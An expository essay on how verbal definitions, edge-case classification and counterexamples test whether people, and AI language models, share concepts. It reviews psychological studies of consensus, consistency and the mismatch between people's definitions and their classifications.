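# Verbal definitions, edge-case classification and counterexamples as tests of shared concepts

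## What it means to share a concept, and three ways to test it

A concept, as cognitive scientists generally use the term, is a mental representation that picks out a category of things. Someone who has the concept of a vehicle can tell vehicles from other things and knows roughly what vehicles are like. To communicate, people need to attach comparable concepts to the same words. Medin and Rips, in *Concepts and Categories*, imagine a speaker whose concept of a cell phone corresponds to the listener's concept of a flashlight. If the speaker asks the listener to make a call, the listener will probably misunderstand.

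People notice a mismatch that large at once, but they may miss smaller ones. Suppose Ruth and Tom both define a vehicle as something that carries people or goods from place to place, but Ruth counts a skateboard as a vehicle and Tom does not. Suppose also that Ruth and Maria agree on whether each item on a long list is a vehicle, but Maria explains the word mainly by wheels. Someone who asked only for definitions would conclude that Ruth shares her concept with Tom and not with Maria, while someone who asked only about items would conclude the opposite.

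The same problem arises with AI language models, because people instruct them in ordinary words. Someone who tells a model to refuse "harmful" requests relies on it to apply that word to the same cases they would. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can define a concept and then misapply it, so a good definition is not enough to show that the model will do this.

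### Extension, intension and the edges of a category

The *extension* of a concept is the set of things it applies to, and its *intension* is the set of properties that characterise those things. In philosophical semantics the two match by definition. *Relationship between Extensions and Intensions in Categorization* (Djalal, Hampton and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the terms as psychologists do. In that usage, a person's extension is the list of members they endorse, and their intension is the properties they believe define the concept. These can fail to match, and an experiment can test whether they do. Researchers can infer a person's extension from what they include and exclude, and their intension from the definitions they give and how important they rate various features.

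*Typicality* is how good an example of a category people judge an item to be. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Familiarity explains only a little of this. The psychologist Gregory Murphy writes in *Categories and Concepts*, a Noba textbook chapter, that he sees rugs and tables every day, yet a table is a much more typical piece of furniture. Typicality depends more on how many features an item shares with the rest of its category and how few it shares with other categories. Penguins do not fly or sing, and they swim expertly with wings that look like fins, which makes them a little like fish. Typicality usually rises and falls with category membership, but the two are not quite the same. Hampton and Passanisi mention in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions* that people rate bats as moderately typical of birds but hardly ever count them as birds.

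A *borderline case* is an item that competent speakers disagree about or hesitate over when deciding whether it belongs to a category. In his entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Paul Égré notes that a car is clearly a vehicle, but people disagree with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about whether an elevator is one. He distinguishes two sources of such doubt. People can set different thresholds, such as the height at which a man counts as tall, or they can disagree about which features matter and how much. Ruth and Tom's dispute could come from either source.

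*Edge case* is a broader term than *borderline case*. It covers any item a tester chooses to probe the boundary of a concept, whether or not people disagree about it. A penguin is clearly a bird, so it is not a borderline case, but it is a useful edge case for testing a definition of a bird that mentions flying.

### What theories of concepts predict

Whether someone's definition ought to match their classifications depends on what a concept is. Psychologists have worked with four main accounts.

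The classical theory holds that a concept is a definition, made up of conditions that every member must meet (necessary conditions) and that together are enough for membership (sufficient conditions). *Bachelor*, for example, is defined as an unmarried man. To classify something, a person checks whether each condition holds, so a full and honest statement of the conditions should reproduce that person's classifications exactly. But the entry on concepts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no uncontroversial successes among philosophers' attempts to find such conditions. Its example is knowledge, where Edmund Gettier challenged the definition "justified true belief" in 1963 and dozens of papers since then have produced no agreed replacement. The classical theory also doesn't explain typicality.

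Prototype theory replaces the definition with a weighted list of features. An item belongs if the weights of the features it has add up to at least a threshold $t$. In symbols, it belongs when $\sum_i w_i f_i \ge t$, where $w_i$ is the weight of feature *i* and $f_i$ is 1 if the item has that feature and 0 if it does not. Invented numbers can illustrate both of the opening cases. Suppose Ruth and Tom both give carrying people or goods a weight of 3, wheels 2 and an engine 2, so that a skateboard scores 5 and a car 7. If Ruth's threshold is 4 and Tom's is 6, they disagree about the skateboard although they would list the same features in the same order. Maria could instead give wheels a weight of 3 and carrying 2, with the same threshold as Ruth, and still agree with her about every possible item. With either set of weights, an item belongs if it has at least two of the three features and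 not otherwise.

So prototype theory predicts that people's definitions will broadly match their classifications but may differ from them in borderline cases. Someone who thinks physical activity matters most in a sport should find hiking a more typical sport than snooker, while someone who puts rules first should find snooker more typical. But a stated definition leaves out the feature weights and the threshold for membership, which decide the hard cases. Hampton (2015), in *Concepts in the Semantic Triangle*, compares this to specifying London by naming Trafalgar Square and giving an approximate size, without tracing the city's boundary on a map. He also points out that a prototype can imitate a classical definition. If two or three features each outweigh all the remaining ones combined, a suitable threshold makes those few individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

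In exemplar theory, a concept contains no summary of the category. A person's concept of a vegetable is the vegetables they remember, and they classify a new item by adding up its similarity to remembered vegetables, fruits, meats and so on. In a 1991 experiment described in the Noba chapter, Allen and Brooks taught people a rule for sorting items, then showed them new items that closely resembled old ones but belonged in a different category under the rule. People often classified these items by resemblance and got them wrong, even though they had learned the rule. If classification generally works this way, people compose definitions when asked, and there is no strong reason for those definitions to match how they classify. Hampton and Passanisi argue that a model that does not represent the importance of features cannot easily explain why people agree about which ones are important. Some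 exemplar models avoid this problem by computing similarity from the features people list, and under those models we should again expect definitions to match classifications.

According to the "theory theory", people classify things using background beliefs about what causes what. The psychologist Frank Keil told children and adults about a raccoon that someone had dyed black with a white stripe and fitted with a sac of smelly stuff, so that it looked like a skunk. Adults and children over four said that it was still a raccoon, but that a coffeepot rebuilt as a bird feeder was now a bird feeder. On this account, definitions and classifications should agree because both draw on the same beliefs. But many people believe that some hidden property, perhaps a set of genes, makes a dog a dog, without being able to say which property it is. Such a person might define dogs by fur and barking, then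 disregard both when classifying an altered animal.

Few researchers now expect one of these accounts to replace the others. According to the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers have gradually accepted that people use prototypes, exemplars and background theories, and that they draw on different stored information on different occasions. If people define words and classify items using different information, their definitions and classifications could disagree. The same mismatch in a language model would then not by itself show that the model differs from people.

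### The three tests

In a definition test, the test-taker states the meaning of a given word, and someone scores the answer. The answer can be a sentence or a list of properties. Djalal and colleagues gave people the names of categories such as fruit and asked them to imagine explaining each one to someone who did not know what it meant. Participants typed in properties and saw no examples until they had finished, so that the examples could not influence their answers.

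In a classification test, respondents judge whether each item in a set falls under a word, and the tester compares their judgments with a reference, such as other people's answers. The same participants then saw fifteen pictures for each category, ten of presumed members and five of presumed non-members, and clicked on those they judged to belong.

In a counterexample test, the respondent is given a word and a proposed definition and must produce a case that the definition gets wrong. Philosophers have worked this way since antiquity. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus proposes that justice is paying back debts, and Socrates asks about a man who lends someone a weapon while sane and asks for it back when crazed. Returning the weapon would pay the debt but would not be just, so the definition is too broad. A definition can also be too narrow, as when *vehicle* is defined as "a machine with an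 engine that carries people", which leaves out bicycles. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play both sides of this exchange. They add two ways a proposed counterexample can fail. The definition may already handle the case correctly, or the case may be too confused or unrealistic to bear on it. For a definition of *neighbor* that required close proximity, one model offered as a counterexample a rural family whose nearest neighbor lives two miles away. The human raters rejected it because two miles can count as close in the country.

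To produce a good counterexample, someone must work out what the definition implies, have a separate sense of where the word applies, and find a case where the two disagree.

The definition and classification tests together have four possible results. Passing both is the best available evidence that a person shares the concept, at least for the items tested. A person who fails both may still have a coherent concept that differs from the usual one. For example, someone might define a vehicle as anything with an engine, and so classify lawnmowers as vehicles but not bicycles.

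Competent speakers often classify well but define badly. A speaker asked to define "dog" may say "a four-legged animal that barks", yet will say without hesitation that a three-legged dog is still a dog, and so is one that has stopped barking with age. This is unsurprising on most of the theories above, and a tester who scored only the definition would underrate what the speaker knows.

A speaker who defines a concept well but classifies badly is more likely to mislead a tester, because a correct definition inspires confidence. With people, that confidence is usually reasonable. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* explains that people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of the countless possible ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule those out. This reasoning does not apply to a speaker who makes other kinds of mistake. Still, a speaker can define well and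 appear to classify badly without misunderstanding the concept. If the tester used Ruth's answers as the reference, Tom would fail on the skateboard only because his threshold is higher.

### Whose usage is the reference

Scoring Tom's answer as a mistake requires a standard, and "human usage" can mean several different ones. If sixty out of a hundred speakers count a skateboard as a vehicle, then by the majority verdict Tom and thirty-nine others are wrong. Hampton thinks that consensus is the sensible standard for words such as "beige" or "tallish", where there is no independent fact to appeal to. Someone who calls deep purple things beige is wrong about the word, but Hampton would not say the same of someone who differs from others over exactly where beige turns into light tan. A bare majority vote on each item would count both people as wrong.

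The alternative is to use the whole spread of verdicts as the reference. If people split sixty-forty on a case, that split is the fact about usage, and either answer is acceptable. Égré calls this permissible disagreement. An individual can still be wrong by rejecting what almost everyone accepts. By this standard, a language model diverges from human usage only if it differs from people more than people differ from one another.

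Expert usage can overrule both. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, defines a whale as a spouting fish with a horizontal tail, and in 1851 many people who worked with whales would have agreed with him. Biologists class it as a mammal because that makes sense of its anatomy and ancestry. Experts have this authority partly because a whole community can be mistaken about what whales are or what causes disease. It is much harder to see how a whole community could be mistaken about what its own word means. Hampton finds examples of both in medicine. Malaria is infection with a particular parasite, so a patient who has the symptoms without the parasite does not have malaria. But "arthritis" covers joint inflammation from over a hundred causes, and it could not turn out that no doctor had ever used the word correctly.

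Finally, an organization may have stipulated a rule. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted to classify Pluto as a dwarf planet, and anyone who still called it a planet was following ordinary usage but breaking the astronomers' rule. Legislators also stipulate rules when they define terms in statutes, although courts still face hard cases about what the definitions cover. If a park's by-laws list skateboards as vehicles, then Tom is wrong inside the park, even if ninety-nine speakers in a hundred agree with him. Following such a rule means setting aside one's own sense of the word. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) found that language models tended to follow a definition in the prompt over the associations they had learned in training.

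## How far people agree with one another and with themselves

If Ruth says that a skateboard is a vehicle and Tom says that it isn't, they may have different concepts, or one of them may be unsure and would answer differently next month. To separate these possibilities, psychologists ask the same people the same questions twice. They compare *consistency*, which is a person's agreement with their own earlier answers, with *consensus*, which is agreement between different people. If consistency is higher than consensus, some of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Both figures are also baselines for judging language models.

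### Sorting items into categories

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty students whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, and repeated the task in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers both times. They disagreed about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their answers between sessions.

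Verheyen, White and Égré report in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* that, overall, 17% of answers in that experiment went against the majority and students changed 12% of their answers after a month. When Hampton, Dubois and Yeh repeated the exercise in 2006, they found 19% and 10%.

The 17% is how often students departed from the majority answer, and the 12% is how often they departed from their own earlier answers. Two students can depart from the majority on different items, so they can disagree with each other more often than either disagrees with the majority. If 17% of students dissented on every item, two students picked at random would disagree on 2 × 0.17 × 0.83, or about 28%, of the items. If the students split evenly on a third of the items and were unanimous on the rest, two students would disagree on about 17%. Two students therefore agreed, on average, on between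 72% and 83% of items, while a single student agreed with their own earlier answers on 88%. If the students had no lasting differences, and each answered at random in proportion to the group's split, they would have contradicted themselves as often as they contradicted one another.

These percentages depend heavily on which items the experimenter picks. Verheyen and colleagues gave sixty students in Belgium lists of mostly borderline cases. For fish, sports and tools, the students changed 16% of their answers after a month, counting changes to or from "unknown". Across all six categories in the study, only eight of the 132 items got the same answer both times from every student, including goldfish, tennis and hammer. No student gave fully consistent answers about tools.

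The wording of a question also affects how many people agree. Hampton's *How do people use and appraise concepts?* reports that 54% of one sample agreed that an elevator is a vehicle, while 80% of another sample from the same population agreed that it is "a machine that is a vehicle". Anything that is a machine and a vehicle is a vehicle, so the second figure should not be higher. Hampton's explanation is that mentioning machines makes people give more weight to features that elevators do have, such as using energy to move things. A fair comparison between people and a model therefore has to use the same items and wording for both.

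### Ratings, examples and definitions

People also differ over how typical an item is. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou reported in 1987 that two people's typicality ratings correlated at only about .3 to .6, while one person's ratings on two occasions correlated at about .8. According to Hampton, the correlation between one person's ratings fell as the interval lengthened, from .92 after an hour to .76 after a month. An experimenter who repeats questions within a single session will therefore probably overestimate how stable people's answers are.

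Yet Barsalou also found that average ratings for a whole group can have a reliability above .90. This is possible because individual quirks cancel out. If any two raters correlate at $r$ on average, the reliability of the mean of $n$ raters is

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With twenty raters, the reliability of the average is .94 when $r = .45$ and still .90 when $r = .3$. The average can therefore be very reliable when individual raters disagree a lot, and a researcher who reports only the average will miss that disagreement.

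In studies published in 1984, Francis Bellezza asked people to produce their own answers instead of rating a list. On two occasions, they generated examples of categories and, in a separate task, definitions. The table below shows his results, as given by Hampton and Passanisi, beside Barsalou's. The last column divides consensus by consistency, a standard statistical correction that estimates how well two people would agree if each gave the same answers every time.

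| Task | Consistency | Consensus | Consensus ÷ consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating typicality (Barsalou) | about .8 | .3 to .6 | .38 to .75 |
| Generating examples (Bellezza) | .69 | .44 | .64 |
| Generating definitions (Bellezza) | .48 | .22 | .46 |

Definitions are the noisiest of the three. People reproduce only about half of their own definition a week later, and their definitions overlap even less with other people's. Noise doesn't seem to fully explain the low agreement between people, since definitions still show less agreement than examples after the correction in the last column. That comparison is rough, though, because it treats overlap between two pieces of writing as an ordinary correlation.

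Some of the noise comes from the scoring. Bellezza broke each definition into separate propositions and counted the ones that matched. Durstewitz and Buehler object in *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) that all-or-nothing matching misses synonyms and partial overlaps. Someone who writes "carries people" one week and "used for transport" the next may mean much the same thing, but the two phrases may not be counted as a match.

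Hampton and Passanisi avoided this difficulty by supplying the features. They asked Italian-speaking students in Sicily to rate how important each feature was for deciding whether something belonged in a category, and how typical each example was of the category. The students repeated both tasks a week later. On each task, the average correlation was about .4 to .5 between two students' ratings and about .6 to .8 between the same student's ratings in the two sessions. The correlations were somewhat lower for features than for examples. So judgments about what characterises a concept seem to be less stable than judgments about its examples, even when nobody has to write a definition. Still, the students were more consistent in rating features than Bellezza's participants were in writing definitions, where the figure was .48.

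Hampton (2020), in *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts*, concludes that these lasting differences probably reflect stable personal versions of particular concepts, which he calls "idio-prototypes". If the differences came only from personal ways of using a rating scale, two students who gave similar ratings for sports should also give similar ratings for science. Hampton found a small effect of this kind, but two students' similarity on one category predicted their similarity on the same category a week later much better than their similarity on a different category.

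### Different thresholds and different orderings

The prototype rule described earlier gives a definite yes or no for every item, so it can't explain why someone would change their answer. Verheyen, Hampton and Storms proposed a model in 2010 that replaces the definite answer with a probability:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\beta_i-\theta_p)}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the degree to which item *i* belongs to the category, $\theta_p$ is person *p*'s threshold, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the probability of a yes rises as an item passes the threshold. An item exactly at someone's threshold has a 50% chance of a yes. Researchers estimate all these values from the pattern of answers, so they don't need to know beforehand which features people care about.

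Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, a car has a degree of membership of 6 and a skateboard 1, and Ruth's threshold is 0 while Tom's is 2. For the skateboard, membership minus threshold is 1 for Ruth and −1 for Tom, so Ruth says yes with probability .73 and Tom with probability .27. If each answer is independent of the last, Ruth will give the same answer on two occasions 61% of the time (.73² + .27²), and she and Tom will agree 39% of the time. For the car, Ruth says yes with probability .998 and Tom with probability .98, so she will almost always agree with Tom and with her own earlier answer. The model thus reproduces McCloskey and Glucksberg's findings that people disagree and change their answers mostly on the items in the middle, and that they agree with themselves more than with others.

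The model also predicts that acceptance rises smoothly with an item's degree of membership. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton checked something close to this by plotting the proportion of yes answers in McCloskey and Glucksberg's data against rated typicality. Most items followed a threshold curve. Some exceptions arose because people rate unfamiliar items as less typical without necessarily doubting that they belong.

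In its simplest form, the model assumes that everyone puts the items in the same order and that people differ only in where they draw the line. Verheyen and Storms tested this in 2013 by checking, for eight categories, whether the model fitted better when people were divided into groups, each with its own ordering. It did for five of the categories. With sports, one group accepted darts, chess and billiards about 80% of the time but hiking only 40% of the time, and the other group showed the reverse pattern. A difference in thresholds could not produce this, because a more permissive group would accept hiking more often as well.

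Hampton points out that the evidence is weak for interpretations such as one group caring about skill or competition and the other about physical effort. Verheyen and Storms had not asked people which features they thought important, so they could only guess at the reasons after seeing how people had sorted the items.

People also don't always stay in the same group. Verheyen and colleagues applied this version of the model to their sixty students' answers from both sessions, treating each student's two sets of answers as if they came from different people. It put 73% of the students in a different group the second time for at least one of the six categories. Those who switched had mostly fitted one group well in the first session and the other well in the second, which suggests that uncertain group assignments don't explain most of the switches. The rate is probably higher than it would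 be for ordinary categories, because the experimenters picked categories already known to divide people into two groups. Still, a student who says no to chess in March and yes in April may have changed their idea of what makes something a sport, rather than just lowered their threshold for calling something one.

### How many versions of a concept there are

To count the groups that people may fall into, Marti, Wu and colleagues, in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people online and assigned each of them one animal or one American politician. Each person answered 36 questions about it, then saw every question a second time. Someone assigned "finch", for example, was asked whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

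The researchers then used a statistical method to group people with similar answers into clusters. It keeps the number of clusters small unless people differ by more than the 12% of answers that changed can explain. With about a hundred people per word, there were 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. To estimate how many clusters they had missed, the researchers used a technique ecologists use to count species. If many clusters contain only one person, a larger sample would probably reveal more. They conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions in the population.

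That number is based on judgments of similarity, and two people could disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin while agreeing about which birds are finches. It also depends on the test, and Marti and colleagues expect that more questions would reveal more clusters. On the other hand, people saw the repeated questions in the same session, so the 88% may overstate how stable their answers are. If so, the method would have treated some ordinary wavering as a difference in concepts and found too many clusters.

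Marti and colleagues also report that two people agreed on 50% of judgments on average, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts. These can't be ordinary agreement rates, because an average as low as 33% is impossible when people choose between two options. Randomly chosen pairs agree least often when the group splits evenly, and even then they agree about half the time. It would therefore be unwise to use the 50% as a baseline for models.

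In an earlier experiment, Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019, *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*) asked 104 people to classify edge cases directly, such as whether dusk is day or night and whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child. Using a similar clustering method, the researchers found about five versions of each word. They deliberately chose cases that would divide people, so this is closer to the most disagreement one could expect than to the usual amount.

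In both experiments, people overestimated how many others would agree with them. In the larger one, they typically guessed that about two-thirds of people would give the same answer, whether the true figure was near zero or near 80%. Their guesses rose only for the questions with the most agreement. This is a good reason not to let one person write the answer key for a classification test, since that person will probably think that most people share even their unusual verdicts.

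Durstewitz and Buehler looked for personal differences in definitions instead. They asked 125 people from 18 countries, most of them non-native speakers of English, to define nine concepts by completing sentences such as "A plant is...". A language model converted each definition into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar meanings would have similar numbers. This method gives partial credit for synonyms, which Bellezza's scoring did not.

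The resulting "sharedness" scores run from .787 for *plant* to .847 for *jacket*, on a scale where even definitions of different words score high. Two people's definitions of *rose* score .846 on average, and by the same formula one person's definition of *rose* and another's of *jacket* would score about .67. The ranking of the concepts is more informative than the scores. In each of the three families that Durstewitz and Buehler tested, people agreed least about the broadest word. For example, they agreed less about *plant* than about *flower* or *rose*. Many tests of concepts use similarly broad words, such as *vehicle*, *furniture* and *sport*.

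They also calculate that individual distinctiveness accounts for 65% to 73% of the variation in how far apart two people's definitions are, so some definitions were far from nearly everybody else's. But each person defined each concept only once, so this result doesn't show whether someone who wrote an unusual definition would write a similar one next month. Bellezza's finding that people reproduce about half of a definition after a week is still the better evidence of how consistent people are over time, though the scoring was cruder.

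### What a model can be expected to match

When people disagree, no model can agree with all of them. If 54% of people say that an elevator is a vehicle, two people chosen at random will agree only about half the time. A model that answered like one more member of the group would agree with the others no more often than that.

A model that always gives the majority answer can match people's answers slightly more often than another person would. For the elevator, it would match 54% of people. Across McCloskey and Glucksberg's lists, the majority answer matched 83% of individual answers, the most that any fixed set of answers could match, while a fellow student would have matched between 72% and 83%. To exceed 83%, a model would need information about the particular student, such as their answers to other questions. So if a model agreed with these students 80% of the time, nearly all of the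 remaining 20% would come from disagreement among the students.

The same reasoning applies to ratings. If two people's typicality ratings correlate at .5, one person's ratings will correlate with the average of a large group at about .71, the square root of .5. A model that scored .71 against the group average would be as close to it as an ordinary member of the group. A researcher who expected .90, roughly the correlation between the averages of two separate groups, would judge the model much less favorably.

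These baselines also describe particular groups of people, and most of the older baselines come from students. Students at one university may well agree with each other more than English speakers in general do. If so, a model could seem to diverge from human usage even when it differs from the students no more than older English speakers would.

People agree even less on definitions. Bellezza's consensus figure was .22, so most people would fail a test that scored a definition by how many of its elements appeared in one other person's definition. A model that did badly on such a test might still be defining the word as people do.

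## Whether people's definitions match their classifications

People agree less about definitions than about examples, but a person with unusual concepts could still define and classify consistently. If Tom says that a sport must be physically demanding, rejects chess and accepts hiking, his classifications match his definition even if few people share it. Psychologists and mathematics educators have looked for this match within individuals, and have found some people who state a definition but classify by something else, and others who classify well by a rule they can't state.

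### Correct definitions, different classifications

Many people would say that water is H2O. Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, tested whether they use the word this way. She asked students how much H2O there is in various liquids, some that people call "water" and some that they don't. According to Tobia, Newman and Knobe, the students put tea at 91% H2O and salt water at 83%, so no minimum percentage of H2O can count salt water as water and exclude tea. Across the paper's four experiments, involving 159 undergraduates, beliefs about H2O did not fully explain which liquids people count as water.

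Malt compared people's use of the word "water" with their beliefs about chemistry, not with definitions they had written. Her results therefore count against H2O as the working definition of water, but someone who gives that definition may not be confused. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia and colleagues returned to a philosophical thought experiment about a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. They found that people consider the liquid water in one sense and not in another, rather than simply denying that it is water, as philosophers had generally assumed they would. People endorse two opposing criteria, and the context affects which one they apply. Someone could therefore define water by its chemistry and still use the other criterion when talking about the sea.

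Mathematicians stipulate what their terms mean, which leaves less room for a second sense. In the modern definition, a function assigns to every element of one set exactly one element of another. The assignment can be arbitrarily irregular, so a rule that gives 0 for every negative number and 7 for every other number is a function, even though its graph has a jump.

In 1989 Shlomo Vinner and Tommy Dreyfus published a study of 271 first-year college students and 36 junior high school teachers in Israel. According to Stevens in *Concept Image*, the questionnaire asked respondents to judge whether various graphs and descriptions were functions and to give reasons. Some rejected a graph because it had a break. Others said that a function can't change its character partway along, or that a single formula has to describe all of it. Vinner and Dreyfus asked "What is a function, in your opinion?"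 only after these questions. Some respondents who gave the modern definition had classified the examples in ways that conflicted with it.

Vinner and Dreyfus called this *compartmentalization*. A person has two potentially conflicting ideas of a function and uses one to define the term and the other to judge cases. They suggested that the second idea comes from textbooks, where nearly every function is a formula. Compartmentalization was less common among students whose degrees required more advanced mathematics. Vinner and Dreyfus attributed some wrong answers to unfamiliarity with the terminology instead. When asked about a function whose values are all equal to each other, some respondents offered *y* = *x*, whose values equal their arguments.

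People can hold conflicting ideas for a long time if nothing brings them to mind together. Tall and Vinner (1981), in *Concept Image and Concept Definition in Mathematics*, used the term "concept image" for everything a person associates with a concept, including mental pictures and procedures, and argued that different questions bring different parts of it to mind. New university students said that 0.999… does not equal 1 when the topic was limits, but wanted to say that it does when they thought about multiplying a third by three. Tall and Vinner also asked 70 students to define the limit of a function. Eighteen gave a formal definition, 14 of them incorrectly. Three of the four who gave a correct definition also used it to work through an example, so people don't always set a correct definition aside, although four students is a very small sample.

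The order of the questions can also change the result. In *Interactions between defining, explaining and classifying*, Alcock and Simpson asked 132 first-year undergraduates to classify fifteen number sequences as increasing, decreasing, both or neither. The standard definitions have some odd consequences. For example, 3, 3, 3, … is increasing because no term is smaller than the one before, and decreasing because no term is larger. Some students wrote a definition, explained the meaning or read a given definition before classifying the sequences, while others classified them first.

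Students classified more accurately if they had first thought about the meaning, and writing a definition or explanation helped more than reading one. Students who classified first wrote worse definitions and explanations. Vinner and Dreyfus's respondents had also classified first, so their classifications may have been less consistent with their definitions than if the question about the definition had come first.

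### Classifying without being able to state the rule

Accurate sorting doesn't require a verbal definition, since trained pigeons can detect cancerous tissue in X-rays about as well as human pathologists, according to *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024). People also learn some categories more easily than they can describe them. In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele made two random patterns of nine dots each and created two categories by distorting each pattern in various ways. People learned to sort the distorted patterns fairly easily, and they could later classify the two originals, which they had never seen. By contrast, people usually have trouble discovering a rule such as "has at least two of these three features", even though it describes a simple prototype category. Ruth and Maria's invented concepts of a vehicle follow that rule.

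Hampton found something similar with everyday words in his doctoral research, published in 1979. He interviewed people in depth about eight categories, asking them seven different questions about what each word meant. Only half of the categories had features that every member must have, and even for those, the interviewees could not say which features they were.

One reason may be that people usually describe categories in generalizations that allow exceptions. "Tigers have stripes" is true even if some tiger has none. In Hampton's example, people agree that a chair is a type of furniture and that a child's car seat is a type of chair, but they typically deny that a car seat is furniture. They would be contradicting themselves if they meant that every chair is furniture, but Hampton thinks they mean only that chairs have enough of the features of furniture. A tester who reads such statements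 as strict rules will wrongly conclude that people contradict themselves.

How much people can report also depends on how a tester asks. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorize strings of letters that followed hidden rules. They could then judge, better than chance, whether new strings followed the rules, but could not say what the rules were. Don Dulany and colleagues objected in 1984 that a general question about the rules was too hard. They had people mark the part of each string that made it acceptable or unacceptable, and found that these marks, treated as simple rules, could account for the judgments. Reber's group replied that people might be marking letters to justify a guess. It is therefore hard to tell whether a person lacks access to a rule or just needs an easier way to report it.

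Someone who treats some members of a category as better examples than others may still define the category and classify its members perfectly. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people rated some odd numbers, such as 3, as better examples than others, such as 447, although they knew exactly what makes a number odd. Hampton makes the same point about British citizens, who can be more or less typical although the law says who is one. Armstrong and her colleagues also found that people tend to overestimate how many ordinary words have clear definitions.

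### Comparing people in pairs

These cases show that people's definitions may not match their classifications, but not how closely the two are usually related. Hampton and Passanisi studied this using differences between people. If people classify by the features they consider important, then two people who agree about the features should also tend to agree about the examples.

In the first part of Study 1, thirty students used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how typical twelve examples were, and how important twelve features were, for each of six categories: insects, sports, fish, tools, science and vegetables. The examples for sports included chess, hiking and ballroom dancing, and the features included "has some rules of play", "requires specific skills" and "produces sweat".

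Three students did not return for the second session two weeks later. Hampton and Passanisi excluded two more whose ratings bore little relation to anyone else's, and five whose ratings were suspiciously alike. One pair's typicality ratings had correlated at .98 or higher in five of the six categories. That left twenty students. The analysis then had three steps:

1. For each category, Hampton and Passanisi correlated every student's typicality ratings with every other student's. Twenty students make 190 pairs, so this gave 190 numbers saying how similarly each pair saw the examples. They did the same for the importance of features.
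2. They measured how well these similarities lasted from one session to the next. The correlation was .28 for examples and .33 for features.
3. They averaged each student's ratings over the two sessions, recalculated the similarities, and correlated the pairs' similarity on examples with their similarity on features. The result was .07.

Even a correlation as low as .07 could have come from something other than shared concepts. Careless students differ from everyone on both tasks, and students who interpret the instructions alike may resemble each other on both. These influences should also produce correlations between different categories, so Hampton and Passanisi correlated students' similarity on the examples of one category, such as fish, with their similarity on the features of another, such as sports. The average correlation was .09. Two students' agreement about the features of fish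 was therefore no better at predicting whether they agreed about which fish were typical than their agreement about the features of sports.

Putting the five students with suspiciously similar ratings back into the analysis raised the correlation within categories from .07 to .15, but it also raised the baseline from .09 to .17. Without this baseline, the first increase would have looked like progress toward the expected result.

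Hampton and Passanisi tried again with four more groups:

| Sample | People | Same category | Baseline (different categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 20 | .07 | .09 |
| Study 2A | 29 | .05 | .04 |
| Study 2B | 28 | −.07 | .04 |
| Study 3 | 23 | .15 | .05 |
| Study 4 | 25 | −.01 | .02 |

In Study 2 the students did the two tasks on separate occasions, in case one had interfered with the other. In Study 3 they ranked the items instead of rating them, with more precise instructions. The difference of .10 in Study 3 was not statistically significant and came from insects, tools and vegetables. In both samples of Study 2, the difference for insects had been slightly in the opposite direction, so it is hard to see a pattern. Study 4 used English-language data on ten categories that Hampton had collected in London in about 1985. The instructions for both tasks had told people to think about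 category membership as well as typicality, which should have brought their answers closer together.

Hampton and Passanisi conclude that people may use separate stores of knowledge for the two tasks. They may judge typicality from remembered examples, and features from a more abstract understanding of how they depend on one another, such as that a bird without wings couldn't fly. The researchers reject the simpler explanation that people can't tell which features matter, because the students' importance ratings were about as stable as their typicality ratings.

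### How much unreliable measurements can hide

A correlation of .07 is less damning than it looks, because neither set of similarities was very reliable. If two quantities have reliabilities $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$, the correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

In Study 1, averaging over two sessions raised the reliabilities to .43 for similarity on examples and .49 for similarity on features. Even if the students' views of examples and features had matched perfectly, the observed correlation would have been about .46 (the square root of .43 × .49), and a true correlation of .3 would have appeared as .14. In Study 2, each student did each task only once. If the reliabilities were the same as for single sessions in Study 1 (.28 and .33), the highest observed correlation possible was about .30.

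Because of this limit, the number of samples matters. Hampton and Passanisi calculate that, if the correlation within categories had really exceeded the baseline by .10, the chance of at least one significant result in the first four samples would have been above 99%. A difference of .10 corresponds to a true correlation of about .2 at the reliability in Study 1 and about .3 at the assumed reliability in Study 2. The studies are therefore strong evidence against the close match that most theories predict, but they could have missed a weak one.

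Djalal and colleagues corrected Hampton and Passanisi's correlations for unreliability and got an average of .35, which they take as a hint of a weak relationship. That figure is probably too high, because the reliabilities they quote, from .18 to .51, match those for single sessions, and Hampton and Passanisi averaged the ratings over both sessions before correlating examples with features. With the reliabilities for the averaged ratings, the corrected correlation is about .15 in Study 1 and .27 in Study 3. Subtracting the baseline first leaves no correlation in Study 1 and one of about .18 in Study 3.

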